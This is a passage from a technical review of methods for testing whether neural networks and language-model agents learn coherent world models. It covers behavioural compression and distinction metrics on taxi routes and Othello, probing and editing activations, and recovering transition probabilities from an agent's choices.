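Trained networks seem to take a similar shortcut. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave every state in a game a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks briefly on a few labelled histories. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A network that had learned the states should give the same label to any two histories that reach the same state. In the board game Othello, the networks did this poorly, and they were especially likely to treat different boards alike when those boards had the same legal next moves. A network trained to write out the board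 often produced a wrong board with the same legal next moves as the real one.

### Compression and distinction on a street with four junctions

Vafa and colleagues (2024) replace the count of legal moves with two measures. *Sequence compression* measures how consistently a model allows the same continuations after two histories that reach the same state. *Sequence distinction* measures how accurately it captures the differences between the valid continuations of two histories that reach different states.

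A network gives every token some probability, so the tester has to decide what counts as allowing a continuation. Vafa and colleagues say that a model *accepts* a continuation if it gives each token in it a probability above a small threshold ε. They then compare two sets of continuations. The true boundary T contains those that are legal from state q₁ but become illegal from q₂ at their very last move. The model's boundary M contains those that the model accepts after history s₁ but rejects after s₂, again only at the last move. Write L(q) for the continuations that are legal from q, A(s) for those that the model accepts after s, and X \ Y for whatever is in X but not in Y. Then

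boundary recall = |T ∩ (A(s₁) \ A(s₂))| / |T|

boundary precision = |M ∩ (L(q₁) \ L(q₂))| / |M|

Recall is the share of real differences that the model gets right, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

Suppose a model learned the four-junction street from short routes, none with more than three moves east. It always judges W correctly but accepts E only if the history contains fewer than three E's. It never accepts an illegal move, because a taxi must drive east at least three times to reach D.

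A compression test can compare the histories E and EEW, which both end at B. After either one, the model correctly accepts both E and W as the next move. But it accepts the continuation EE only after E, because after EEW the last move would be the fourth E. Since both histories end at the same junction, the true boundary is empty and recall is undefined. The model's boundary contains EE, so precision is 0. (If the model's boundary were empty, precision would count as 1.) Checking only one move ahead would miss the fault. So would checking only whether the continuations accepted after EEW are also accepted after E, because all of them are. The comparison is therefore worth running in both directions.

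The distinction test compares E, which ends at B, with EE, which ends at C. The table lists every continuation of up to four moves that belongs to either boundary.

| Continuation | From B | From C | Model after E | Model after EE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EE | legal | illegal | accepts | rejects |
| EWEE | legal | illegal | rejects | rejects |
| WEEE | legal | illegal | rejects | rejects |
| EWE | legal | legal | accepts | rejects |
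| WEE | legal | legal | accepts | rejects |
| EWWE | legal | legal | accepts | rejects |
| WEWE | legal | legal | accepts | rejects |

Three continuations really separate B from C, and the model gets one of them right, so recall is 1/3. The model separates the two histories by five continuations, but only EE is a real difference, so precision is 1/5.

A tester needs to measure both compression and recall. The Connect-4 model that ignores the board has perfect compression because it treats all histories alike, but its recall is 0 for every pair of different states.

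### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues first applied these measures to taxi routes in Manhattan. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination, so there are about 21 million states. Each training sequence gives an origin and a destination, followed by a list of compass directions. The researchers trained transformers from scratch on three kinds of route: shortest paths between real pickup and drop-off points, "noisy" shortest paths that allow for random traffic delays, and random walks. The largest networks had 1.5 billion parameters.

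All three networks did very well on the older measures. For new pairs of origin and destination, 96% to 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the shortest-path network's routes were the shortest possible. Almost every next turn the networks predicted was legal. They scored much lower on the new measures, at a threshold of 0.01.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
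|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The shortest-path network's low distinction recall is fairly weak evidence of a faulty world model. Shortest paths never waste a turn, so the network learned to give wasteful turns a low probability, and the measure counts those turns as ones the network predicts to be illegal. Its compression score is stronger evidence, because the shortest way from an intersection to a destination doesn't depend on how the taxi got there. The noisy network's compression score is somewhat weaker evidence, since the turns a taxi has taken so far give some information about where the delays are.

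Vafa and colleagues also drew the maps implied by the networks' routes. They sampled 6,400 routes from each network and fed them to an algorithm that started with the real intersections and added streets as the routes used them. When a route took a turn that doesn't exist, the algorithm invented the street that let the route then follow the real map for as long as possible. Even so, the random-walk network's map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. When the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the network's own error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random. But the errors don't necessarily come from a bad internal map, because Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate one inside the random-walk network.

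Detours made the networks worse at navigation. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's turn with a random legal one. At a probability of 1%, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path network fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97% of the time at a probability of 50%, and 74% of the time at 75%. In the hardest test, the replacement was the legal turn that the network ranked lowest, and the random-walk network's share of valid routes at a probability of 75% fell to 51%.

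The networks with better scores also handled detours better. Vafa and colleagues take this as support for their measures, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only three networks. Random walks contain many odd turns, so training on odd turns could explain both the better scores and the better handling of detours.

### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast between two existing Othello networks, one trained on championship games and the other on random legal games. The two did about equally well on older tests. But the championship network scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the random-game network scored 0.98 and 1.00. When they replaced a tenth of the moves with random legal ones, only 5% of the championship network's games stayed legal throughout, compared with 97% of the random-game network's.

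The 0.98 may be slightly inflated. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out that when two randomly sampled Othello games reach the same board, they almost always contain the same moves in a different order. A network could match such games by detecting the reordering, without working out the board. The random-game network's distinction scores are harder to explain this way, because they depend on which moves the rules allow.

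The seating puzzles are the closest of these tests to an agent's work, because they use off-the-shelf language models and ordinary sentences. Three people sit in three seats, and statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1" narrow down the six possible arrangements. The state is the set of arrangements that remain. For example, "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" leaves the same single arrangement as "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3", so a model should judge any further statement the same way after either description.

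Vafa and colleagues couldn't see the probabilities of some of these models, so they asked each model whether a further statement was possible and let it reason before answering. They tried five statements for each of 100 states, and counted a state as a failure if the model's answers differed on any of the five. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed the whole arrangement, but scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. Compression scores ranged from 0.08 for Llama 2 70B to 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 110B.

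Scoring by the worst of five answers is strict. Suppose a model makes random mistakes in 16% of its judgements. It then gives matching answers about one statement with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or about 0.73, and about all five with probability 0.73⁵, or about 0.21. So GPT-4's score could come from random reasoning errors and doesn't prove that GPT-4 represented the seating differently after each description.

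### Newer networks and newer language models

All of those language models are now several generations old. Later work has mostly repeated the Manhattan test on new networks. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the random-walk routes for six passes through the data instead of one. An ordinary transformer scored 0.65 on compression, and one that also learned to predict its own next internal state scored 0.71. With random detours at three quarters of the turns, 95% of the second network's routes were valid, compared with 85% of the ordinary transformer's.

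Another of their networks is evidence against treating the compression score as a measure of robustness. This network, trained to predict several tokens at once, scored only 0.32 on compression. Under the same detours, however, it produced valid routes 87% of the time, slightly more often than the ordinary transformer, which had twice its compression score.

New training methods have helped much less on shortest paths. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) raised compression from 0.108 to 0.143 with their best method, but distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285. The choice of training routes seems to matter far more than the training method.

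The evidence on recent general-purpose language models comes from looser tests. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) is a benchmark in which one language model simulates an iPhone that another operates. To choose the simulator, the paper compares how often each model returns exactly the same result when given the same action again. Claude Opus 4.5 did so 93.3% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 85.2% and GPT-5 83.6%. Gemini and GPT-5 nearly always changed the right settings but varied details such as coordinates or the wording of a message. The test repeats a single action instead of reaching one state by different routes, so a model could pass it and still fail at compression.

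*Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) stays closer to the Myhill–Nerode idea. A model writes out the chess position after a list of moves, and the test scores how closely the legal continuations from that position match those from the true one. Longer histories remain hard even for recent models. In *Grid-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave the complete state of a small world correctly in 95% of cases after one event but in only 13% after 64 events.

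### How the tester's choices change the score

The threshold ε has a large effect on the results. If a network gives a street a probability of 0.012 after one history and 0.009 after another, this tiny difference counts as a compression failure at a threshold of 0.01. Vafa and colleagues tried several thresholds on the random-walk network, using a smaller sample than in their main experiment.

| Threshold ε | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
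|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At the lowest threshold, the network accepts almost everything, so it rarely treats two histories differently. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network is incoherent at every threshold. This is right in that no row is perfect, but the network looks much better at a threshold of 0.0001 than the headline score of 0.50 suggests, so a tester should report results for the whole range of thresholds.

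Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call the threshold ad hoc and avoid it by playing chess against the network. Their opponent always picks the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. The networks trained on the largest datasets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary tests. Yet one of these, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 97% of its games against this opponent. Another, trained on 16 million human games, failed in fewer than 40% of its games, but this rose to 86% when each game began with 60 random legal moves. The method also works in worlds too complicated for a DFA, but it only finds illegal moves, so it can't catch a network that wrongly rejects legal ones, as the model of the four-junction street did.

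The length of the continuations also affects the scores. On single next moves, the random-walk network scored 100% for compression, compared with 50% on full routes. Long continuations can be hard for reasons unrelated to recognising the state. Beckmann and colleagues kept pairs of histories fixed and moved the destination further away, which made the continuations longer. The compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the network's activations at the start of the continuation almost always indicated the taxi's correct intersection. Testers who report scores separately for each length can see at what length the failures begin.

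Scores also fall as the tester samples more continuations, because a single mismatch fails a pair of histories. For the shortest-path network, compression fell from 0.14 with ten samples to 0.10 with thirty. Scores also depend on which states are tested. Vafa and colleagues drew states evenly from the whole map, including many combinations of place and destination that a real taxi would rarely meet. They found that compression was worse at intersections with more two-way streets. For an agent that spends money, it makes sense to sample more heavily from states where a mistake is expensive.

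All of these tests need a world whose rules the tester knows, because otherwise the tester can't tell which histories lead to the same state. A real booking site is unsuitable because other customers buy seats at unpredictable times. But a tester can build a mock site with fixed rules, prepare pairs of transcripts that end in the same bookings, and ask the agent which of several actions would succeed. The two transcripts have to match in everything that affects what should happen next, including what the user has said. If the user complained about row 12 in only one of them, the agent has good reason to act differently. The tester should also run each transcript several times, because if an agent's answers vary between identical runs, that variation will seem to be an effect of the different histories.

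## Looking inside a model for the map behind its outputs

When the Manhattan network accepts a continuation after one route and rejects it after another, the fault could be in its map of the streets, its record of where the taxi is, or the way it chooses turns. Behavioural tests don't easily distinguish these causes. If the weights are open, a tester can look for the map in the activations and then edit it to see whether the routes change.

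### Training a probe

The standard example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer introduced in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) and trained on 20 million random legal games of Othello. Its only input was a list of moves, with no picture of the board. To find out whether it represented the board internally, the researchers ran it on partial games and saved each layer's activations at the latest move as a vector x of 512 numbers. They labelled each vector with the true contents of every square (black, white or empty), trained a classifier on 80% of the labelled vectors and tested it on the rest.

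The simplest classifier is a linear probe, which computes three scores, Wx, from a learned matrix W and picks the label with the highest score. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, compared with about 27% on an untrained network with random weights. A tester needs this comparison because even random weights pass on some information about the moves. A probe with one hidden layer got 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

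The linear probes had failed because of their labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) relabelled the discs as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it was. A linear probe then read up to 99.6% of squares correctly from the same network. A probe may therefore fail only because the tester looked for the wrong description. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* describes a similar case, a Sudoku network that organises the puzzle by rows, columns and boxes rather than by single cells.

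An accurate probe can mislead too. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama-2 models the names of almost 40,000 places and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. With the largest model, the probe explained 91% of the variation. But it could have done well even if the activations encoded only each place's country, because it could learn where the countries are from the training labels. When Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the training data, the average error for its places rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. So the activations encode more than each place's country, but the probe had learned part of the map from its labels.

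A more powerful probe may compute the state itself. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) describes a decoder that follows short artificial stories sentence by sentence. It recovered the state of the story with 98.1% accuracy from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, and with 98.5% accuracy from the input vectors for the words of each sentence, before the model had processed them. The decoder could therefore combine the events without relying on the language model's processing.

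### Editing what the probe reads

Even a simple, accurate probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether Othello-GPT used the board state in its activations, Li and colleagues changed the activations until their probe read one square differently, say black instead of white, and let the network finish. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's N top-ranked moves, counting the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. The average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, which is hard to explain if the network had only memorised games.

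Nanda and colleagues achieved much the same by adding one vector at each layer:

x′ = x + αv

Here v is the direction that their linear probe found for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the strength of the edit. They also found that the network probably doesn't rely only on the board to find legal moves. In the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. Edits to the board still changed the moves in these positions, so the network seems to use several mechanisms in parallel. An intervention can therefore show that a network uses its board without showing that the network always depends on it.

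### The map inside the Manhattan network

Beckmann and colleagues used these methods on the larger of the random-walk networks, the one with the tangled street map. For each intersection v, they averaged the network's activations over many visits to get c_v, and subtracted the average over all intersections, c̄:

u_v = c_v − c̄

The vector u_v is the network's *direction* for that intersection. The taxi's position on a new ride was estimated as the intersection whose average c_v was closest to the current activations. This estimate was correct at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

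They then changed this encoded position to test whether the network used it. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, one block south of its goal, so its next move should be north. From another intersection, T, one block west of the goal, the next move should be east. The researchers subtracted the direction for X from the activations, added the direction for T, and checked whether the network now output east. In a sample of 200 such scenes, it made the move that suited T 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used the directions of random intersections and 0% without an edit. Over the whole map, the edit worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, though one success is a weak criterion. It worked in more than half of the scenes for 94% of intersections and in every scene for 66%. This is strong evidence that the network uses the position it encodes.

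The evidence for streets is a little weaker. In one test, the researchers added the direction for an intersection, fed the network a move, and measured which of 4,516 intersection directions grew most. The correct next intersection came first for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. In another test, linear probes predicted the next intersection from the activations during ordinary rides, with 89.2% accuracy at intersections left out of their training. Beckmann and colleagues now trust the probes more because, when they followed a smaller network through training, its score on the first test fell in the later stages while its probe accuracy and driving improved. This is a sensible reason, but the probes cannot show whether the network uses the street information they detect.

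The network also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a *goal compass*, a two-dimensional plane in its activations where the angle encodes the direction from the taxi to its goal. When they set this angle to a bearing of their choice, the taxi's course over the next twelve moves was typically within about 18° of it. When they removed the plane, the share of rides that reached a goal 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%, although more than 99% of moves still followed real streets. Removing a random plane had no such effect.

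The network also computes its current position by updating the positions it encoded at earlier steps, rather than recomputing it from the full list of turns. On rides of about thirty moves, erasing those earlier positions cut the accuracy of decoding the current one from 99.8% to 14.8%, while erasing the encoded moves left it at 99%. An error in one encoded position can therefore affect later steps.

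### How overlapping directions lead to illegal moves

The network has 1,600 numbers at each layer to encode over 4,500 intersections, and most of the variation between intersections lies in only 244 dimensions. The directions that encode the intersections can't all be perpendicular to one another in so few dimensions, so they overlap, which is called *superposition*.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose a network encodes three intersections in two dimensions, using these directions of length 1:

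A = (1, 0)  B = (0.8, 0.6)  C = (0, 1)

To find how active an intersection is, multiply the activations by its direction, entry by entry, and add the results. If the taxi is at A, the network writes sA, where s is the strength of the signal. Let the rest of its computation add noise of (0, 3), so that the activations are (s, 3). The intersections then have these activities:

| Signal strength s | A (true) | B | C | Most active |
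|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.8 | 3 | A |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | B |
| 1 | 1 | 2.6 | 3 | C |

The noise is the same in every row. As the signal weakens, the network first confuses A with B, whose direction overlaps with A's, and then with C, whose direction doesn't.

Whether confusing two locations matters depends on which moves are legal at each. Suppose a taxi can go north or east from both A and B, but only west from C. Confusing A with B does no immediate harm, because any move that is legal at B is also legal at A. B overtakes A when s falls below 9, but the taxi makes no illegal move until C overtakes B, when s falls below 1.5. If B and C swapped their legal moves, the taxi would start making illegal moves as soon as s fell below 9.

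The real network has roughly this helpful arrangement, which Beckmann and colleagues call *affordance packing*. They grouped the intersections by their legal moves, which gave 104 groups. For 91% of intersections, the direction was closer to its own group's average than to any other group's. That figure is slightly inflated because each average includes the intersection being compared, but 61% of intersections had exactly the same legal moves as the intersection with the nearest direction.

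Beckmann and colleagues then examined rides like those behind the tangled map. The goals were typically 32 moves away, compared with nine in training, and 8.5% of the rides included an illegal move. The table gives median values for three kinds of mistake in which a wrong intersection became the most active.

| Kind of mistake | Signal for the true intersection | Overlap of the two directions (cosine) | Legal moves in common |
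|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless slip | 360 | 0.65 | all |
| Fatal slip | 244 | 0.38 | a third |
| Full corruption | 171 | 0.08 | none |

Fatal slips and full corruption account for just over half of the illegal moves. In another quarter, the true intersection was still the most active, but weaker activity for wrong intersections was enough to promote an illegal move. Most of the rest came late in long rides, when a signal to give up and stop had also appeared. The researchers tested this explanation by removing all position activity except that for the true intersection, which reduced the probability of an illegal move by 63% to 90%, depending on the kind of failure.

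The signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such states were rare in training. They made up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of the test rides, but accounted for 57% of the test's illegal endings.

### Does the map answer the behavioural verdict?

Vafa and colleagues concluded in 2024 that their networks were very far from recovering the true street map. Beckmann and colleagues reply that the random-walk network encodes the map but sometimes fails to track the current position on it. They examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. For both routes in every pair, they decoded the correct, shared intersection from the network, even in the 94 pairs that failed the test.

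If the network correctly represents its position at the end of both routes, the failures must arise later, probably from illegal moves. When the researchers moved the goal further away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167 and illegal moves rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand moves. The test samples 30 continuations from each pair, and with the most distant goals a typical continuation was about 85 moves long. At that length and error rate, roughly 16 of the 30 would contain an illegal move, and one disagreement is enough to fail the pair.

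This is a good answer to the claim that a failed pair means the network confused the two endpoints, but it doesn't show that the network treats the two routes alike. Decoding requires only that the right intersection be the most active, as A is in the first row of the toy example, where B is nearly as active. Because the network keeps reading its earlier positions, two routes can also still affect it differently after they meet.

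Beckmann and colleagues also tried to repair the network by adding the correct position after every move. The share of rides without illegal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but the compression score rose only from 0.524 to 0.691, which left about two thirds of the shortfall. The edit strengthened the signal without removing the noise, so a better repair might do more. So far, losing track of position explains only part of the compression result.

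The random-walk network seems to have a coherent map, but it doesn't always navigate coherently. It has a consistent map and uses it to choose its moves, so it meets most of the strong definition from van Duijn and colleagues, though it only partly meets the requirement that the model carry over to new situations. Coherence also includes the fit between representations and actions. That fit is missing when the network encodes the real streets but sends a taxi down one that doesn't exist.

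Whether the network loses its place or never learned the streets matters most to someone who wants to fix it. More training on long, difficult rides should help with the first problem, but the second requires different data. Someone who is only deciding whether to ride in the taxi can rely on the behavioural result. Two smaller random-walk networks confirm that networks with similar maps can differ in reliability. Their maps were about as good as the large network's, but they lost their place at most a third as often and handled detours better. Their longer training may partly explain this.

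The defence does not extend to the networks trained on shortest paths, for which the original verdict looks about right. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 12.7% of intersections in the ordinary shortest-path network and 17.1% in the noisy one. Their street probes were right 23.5% of the time in the ordinary network and 12.2% in the noisy one. Both networks represented direction but did not have much of a map.

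Even here, the choice of method affects the result. In a separate experiment on the ordinary shortest-path network, a trained probe read the taxi's position with 92.3% accuracy, while the method based on averages reached 53.9%. But when the researchers used the probe's directions to edit the position inside the network, the network made the right move only 20.5% of the time, compared with 35.5% using the averages. Judging the network by the probe's accuracy alone would therefore greatly overstate how useful its map is.

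### Learning a new task from a few examples

The random-label test that Vafa and colleagues introduced in 2025 checks whether a network has an *inductive bias* towards the states of a world, meaning that it tends to extend a few examples in ways that depend on the state. The test does not look for a map in the activations, so the tester only has to know which histories reach the same state and does not have to guess the network's format, such as "mine" and "yours".

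For Othello, let φ(x) be the board after history x, and m(x) the label that the network gives x after its brief training. The test has two scores:

respecting state: how often m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′)

distinguishing state: how often m(x) ≠ m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

Both scores are averages over many sets of random labels, rescaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A transformer that had learned to play legal Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62. The same architecture without Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game appears to have lowered both scores.

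A test with random labels can understate how useful Othello training is. When the new task was to tell whether black or white had more discs, the network with Othello training reached 95.6% accuracy and the one without it reached 75.4%. Random labels have no pattern across boards, so a network that treats similar boards similarly scores lower on them, even though treating boards this way helps with counting discs. The test does measure whether a network can tell exact states apart, but many real tasks don't require that.

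The experiment on planetary orbits is more damaging. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They used a program to search for a formula that fit the transformer's force predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. When the program was run on predictions from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time. The transformer had evidently learned to continue orbits without learning a law it could reuse.

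Both groups found that networks tend to treat states with the same legal next moves alike, but they interpret this differently. Vafa and colleagues took it as a sign that networks learn a coarse substitute for the state. In the Manhattan network, the same tendency coexists with an accurate map and protects it from noise. These findings are compatible, because if two intersections have overlapping directions, a few examples about one will probably affect predictions about the other, even when a probe can tell them apart. A poor inductive bias is therefore good evidence that the network may misapply what it learns next, but only weak evidence that the map is missing.

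### What carries over to large language models

The Manhattan network models one city whose streets never change, and the researchers had the correct map to compare it with. A language model that runs a booking agent has to build its picture of the bookings from the prompt. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found representations of the board in seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, but only after training them on Othello, so their result doesn't show that a model can build such a picture from a prompt.

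In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), Lepori, Linzen and colleagues tested models in a situation closer to an agent's. They assigned unrelated words to the points of a grid and gave models a long random walk over it as a list of words. In Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models, the activations gradually came to mirror the grid, with neighbouring words closer together. The models could usually continue the walk with a valid next word. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to begin a reply before naming the next word, although their activations reflected the grid equally well. Lepori and colleagues call such a representation *inert* because it can be decoded from the activations but the model does not use it for the task.

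In a harder task, the models had to infer a rule, such as "go two steps down the grid", from examples and apply it to a new word. The best results were around 40%, on the smallest grid. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, some models exceeded 75% on that grid, so they could follow the rule but had trouble applying it to a grid they had worked out themselves. An agent therefore has a reason to keep an explicit list of the seats it holds.

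Other recent work finds similar gaps. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports that a Gemma model encodes whether an earlier gain or loss is final or only on paper, but that editing this signal does not reliably change the risks the model takes. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), an agent moves through a grid with walls. Its activations contain information about the grid, but in three cases it correctly reported that a direction was blocked and went that way anyway. The researchers could also read from its activations how decisive it was about its next action, but editing that signal did not reliably steer the agent.

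Failed edits should be interpreted as cautiously as successful probes. In the random-walk network, which certainly uses its position, edits along trained probe directions worked at most 59% of the time, compared with 93% for directions based on averages. If the researchers had tried only the probe directions, they would have underestimated how much the network relies on its map. A failed edit in Gemma may mean that the model doesn't use the signal, or that the researchers edited along the wrong direction or at the wrong layer.

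Lepori and colleagues also gave the grid task to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason at length before they answer. These models did better than the open ones when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids, though newer models may do better. The Gemini models applied the rule almost perfectly once they had the coordinates, so the rule was not the difficulty. Because the weights are not public, the researchers couldn't check whether the grid was missing from the activations or present but unused. Instead, they asked the Gemini models to describe the layout in words, and the models usually recognised a grid.

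## Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

A tester who cannot see an agent's weights can offer it choices whose best answer depends on how the environment works, then infer its world model from what it picks. The tester can also ask the agent to describe its environment, but the agent may not act on its description. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that the choice method recovers the environment's transition probabilities, within a known error, from any sufficiently capable agent. They conclude that every such agent has learned a world model, whatever its design or training.

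### What the theorem assumes

The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. This last condition excludes a booking site that sells non-refundable fares, because no action undoes the payment.

The agent is a rule that takes a history and a goal and returns one action, with no randomness. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can also offer alternatives. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest alternative. The *failure rate* δ limits how far the agent may fall short on any goal of depth n or less:

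P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes only this competence, and nothing about the agent's beliefs or the consistency of its preferences.

### Ten requests for an upgrade

Suppose a mock booking site has a button that requests a free upgrade. The site grants each request independently with probability 30%, then returns to the same page. The agent has used the site before, and the tester wants to know what it has learned about the button. For each number k, the tester gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can click "left" and then receive at most k upgrades from ten requests, or click "right" and then receive more than k. The first click only commits the agent to one of these alternatives.

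| k | Left: at most k upgrades | Right: more than k upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The best possible agent clicks right up to k = 2 and left from k = 3. The tester divides the switching point, 3, by the number of requests, 10, and gets the true probability, 3/10. In general, the best possible agent switches at the median number of successes, which is always within one of the average. The tester needs only the first click for each k and can repeat the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome.

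A weaker agent may switch too early or too late. With δ = 0.1, it still has to switch at k = 3, because clicking left at k = 2 would succeed 38% of the time, well below the required 90% of 62%. With δ = 0.5, it may click either way at k = 2 and k = 3, so the tester's estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4.

### How accurate the recovered model is

Each request counts as two sub-goals, making the request and getting a particular result, and the first click adds one more. Ten requests therefore make a goal of depth 21. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, then

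|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With n = 51 (25 requests) and δ = 0.1, the error for P = 0.5 is at most about 0.105. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, the agent would have to be equally competent at goals more than 5,500 sub-goals deep.

For P = 0.01 the limit is about 0.021, twice the probability, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen. Whenever P is below about 2.7%, 25 requests are more likely to produce no upgrades than at least one, so even a perfect agent clicks left for every k. It would do the same if upgrades were impossible, so its clicks don't show whether upgrades are rare or impossible. The difference would matter if the event were a double charge on the user's card.

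The limit is zero when P is 0 or 1, because an agent with any failure rate below 1 must avoid an alternative that cannot succeed. The choices of an agent that often fails can therefore still show that its world model contains a fixed rule, such as that releasing a seat always frees it.

At n = 1 the formula gives no limit, and a second theorem from Richens and colleagues shows that a better proof would not supply one. If an agent pursues only goals that its first action must achieve immediately, its choices reveal no limit on any transition probability, even if the agent is perfect. For example, if two buttons that request an upgrade are equally likely to succeed, clicking either one is optimal whether they succeed 1% or 99% of the time. If one button is better, the agent's choice reveals which, but not how often either succeeds. So an agent can score highly on single tool calls while knowing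 only which action is best.

### Agents that break the assumptions

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still worked fairly well. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error was 0.066 with goals of depth up to 10 and 0.031 with goals of depth up to 600. For agents trained on 500 steps, the corresponding errors were 0.171 and 0.155.

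However, these agents planned with an explicit model that they had estimated from their training steps. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but it doesn't test the more surprising claim that an agent built without an explicit model must still have one. For the agents with little training, deeper goals probably helped so little because the agents' own models were wrong, and deeper goals only measured those errors more precisely.

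The method is useful for judging coherence. Richens and colleagues point out that if an agent does well according to its own model, rather than the true one, the same procedure recovers that model. An agent that believes the site grants half of all requests would switch at 5. The tester could then conclude that the agent's choices are consistent with each other but rest on a false belief.

### What it means for a policy to contain a model

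Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy determines the transition probabilities. They don't claim that the agent uses them to plan or knows them in any deeper sense. An agent could store a list of switching points, one for each action and outcome, and look up the right one whenever it faces a bet of this kind. The list would contain the same information as a table of probabilities, but the agent might be unable to use it for anything else. The agent might also fail Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's test for a model inside a network, which requires that the model can be recovered from the activations with a simple function. Richens and colleagues' procedure combines the agent's answers to many separate goals, so no single set of activations has to contain the result.

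A proof in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that the bets require little planning. After the first choice, an agent can do as well as possible by moving at random, because the goals have no deadline and it will eventually reach the right state and take the right action. It needs only the probability in question and enough arithmetic to tell which alternative is more likely. Being good at these bets is therefore almost the same as knowing the transition probabilities, which makes the theorem less surprising than its title suggests. The theorem's strength comes from defining a general agent as one that is competent at every goal up to a certain depth, including these bets.

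Real agents may not fit that definition. A language-model agent might book flights well but misjudge which of two binomial totals is more likely. Its clicks would then reveal less than it knows about the site. Richens and colleagues concede that their method can miss knowledge in an agent that plans badly, and that probes might find this knowledge.

### Guarantees for single transitions

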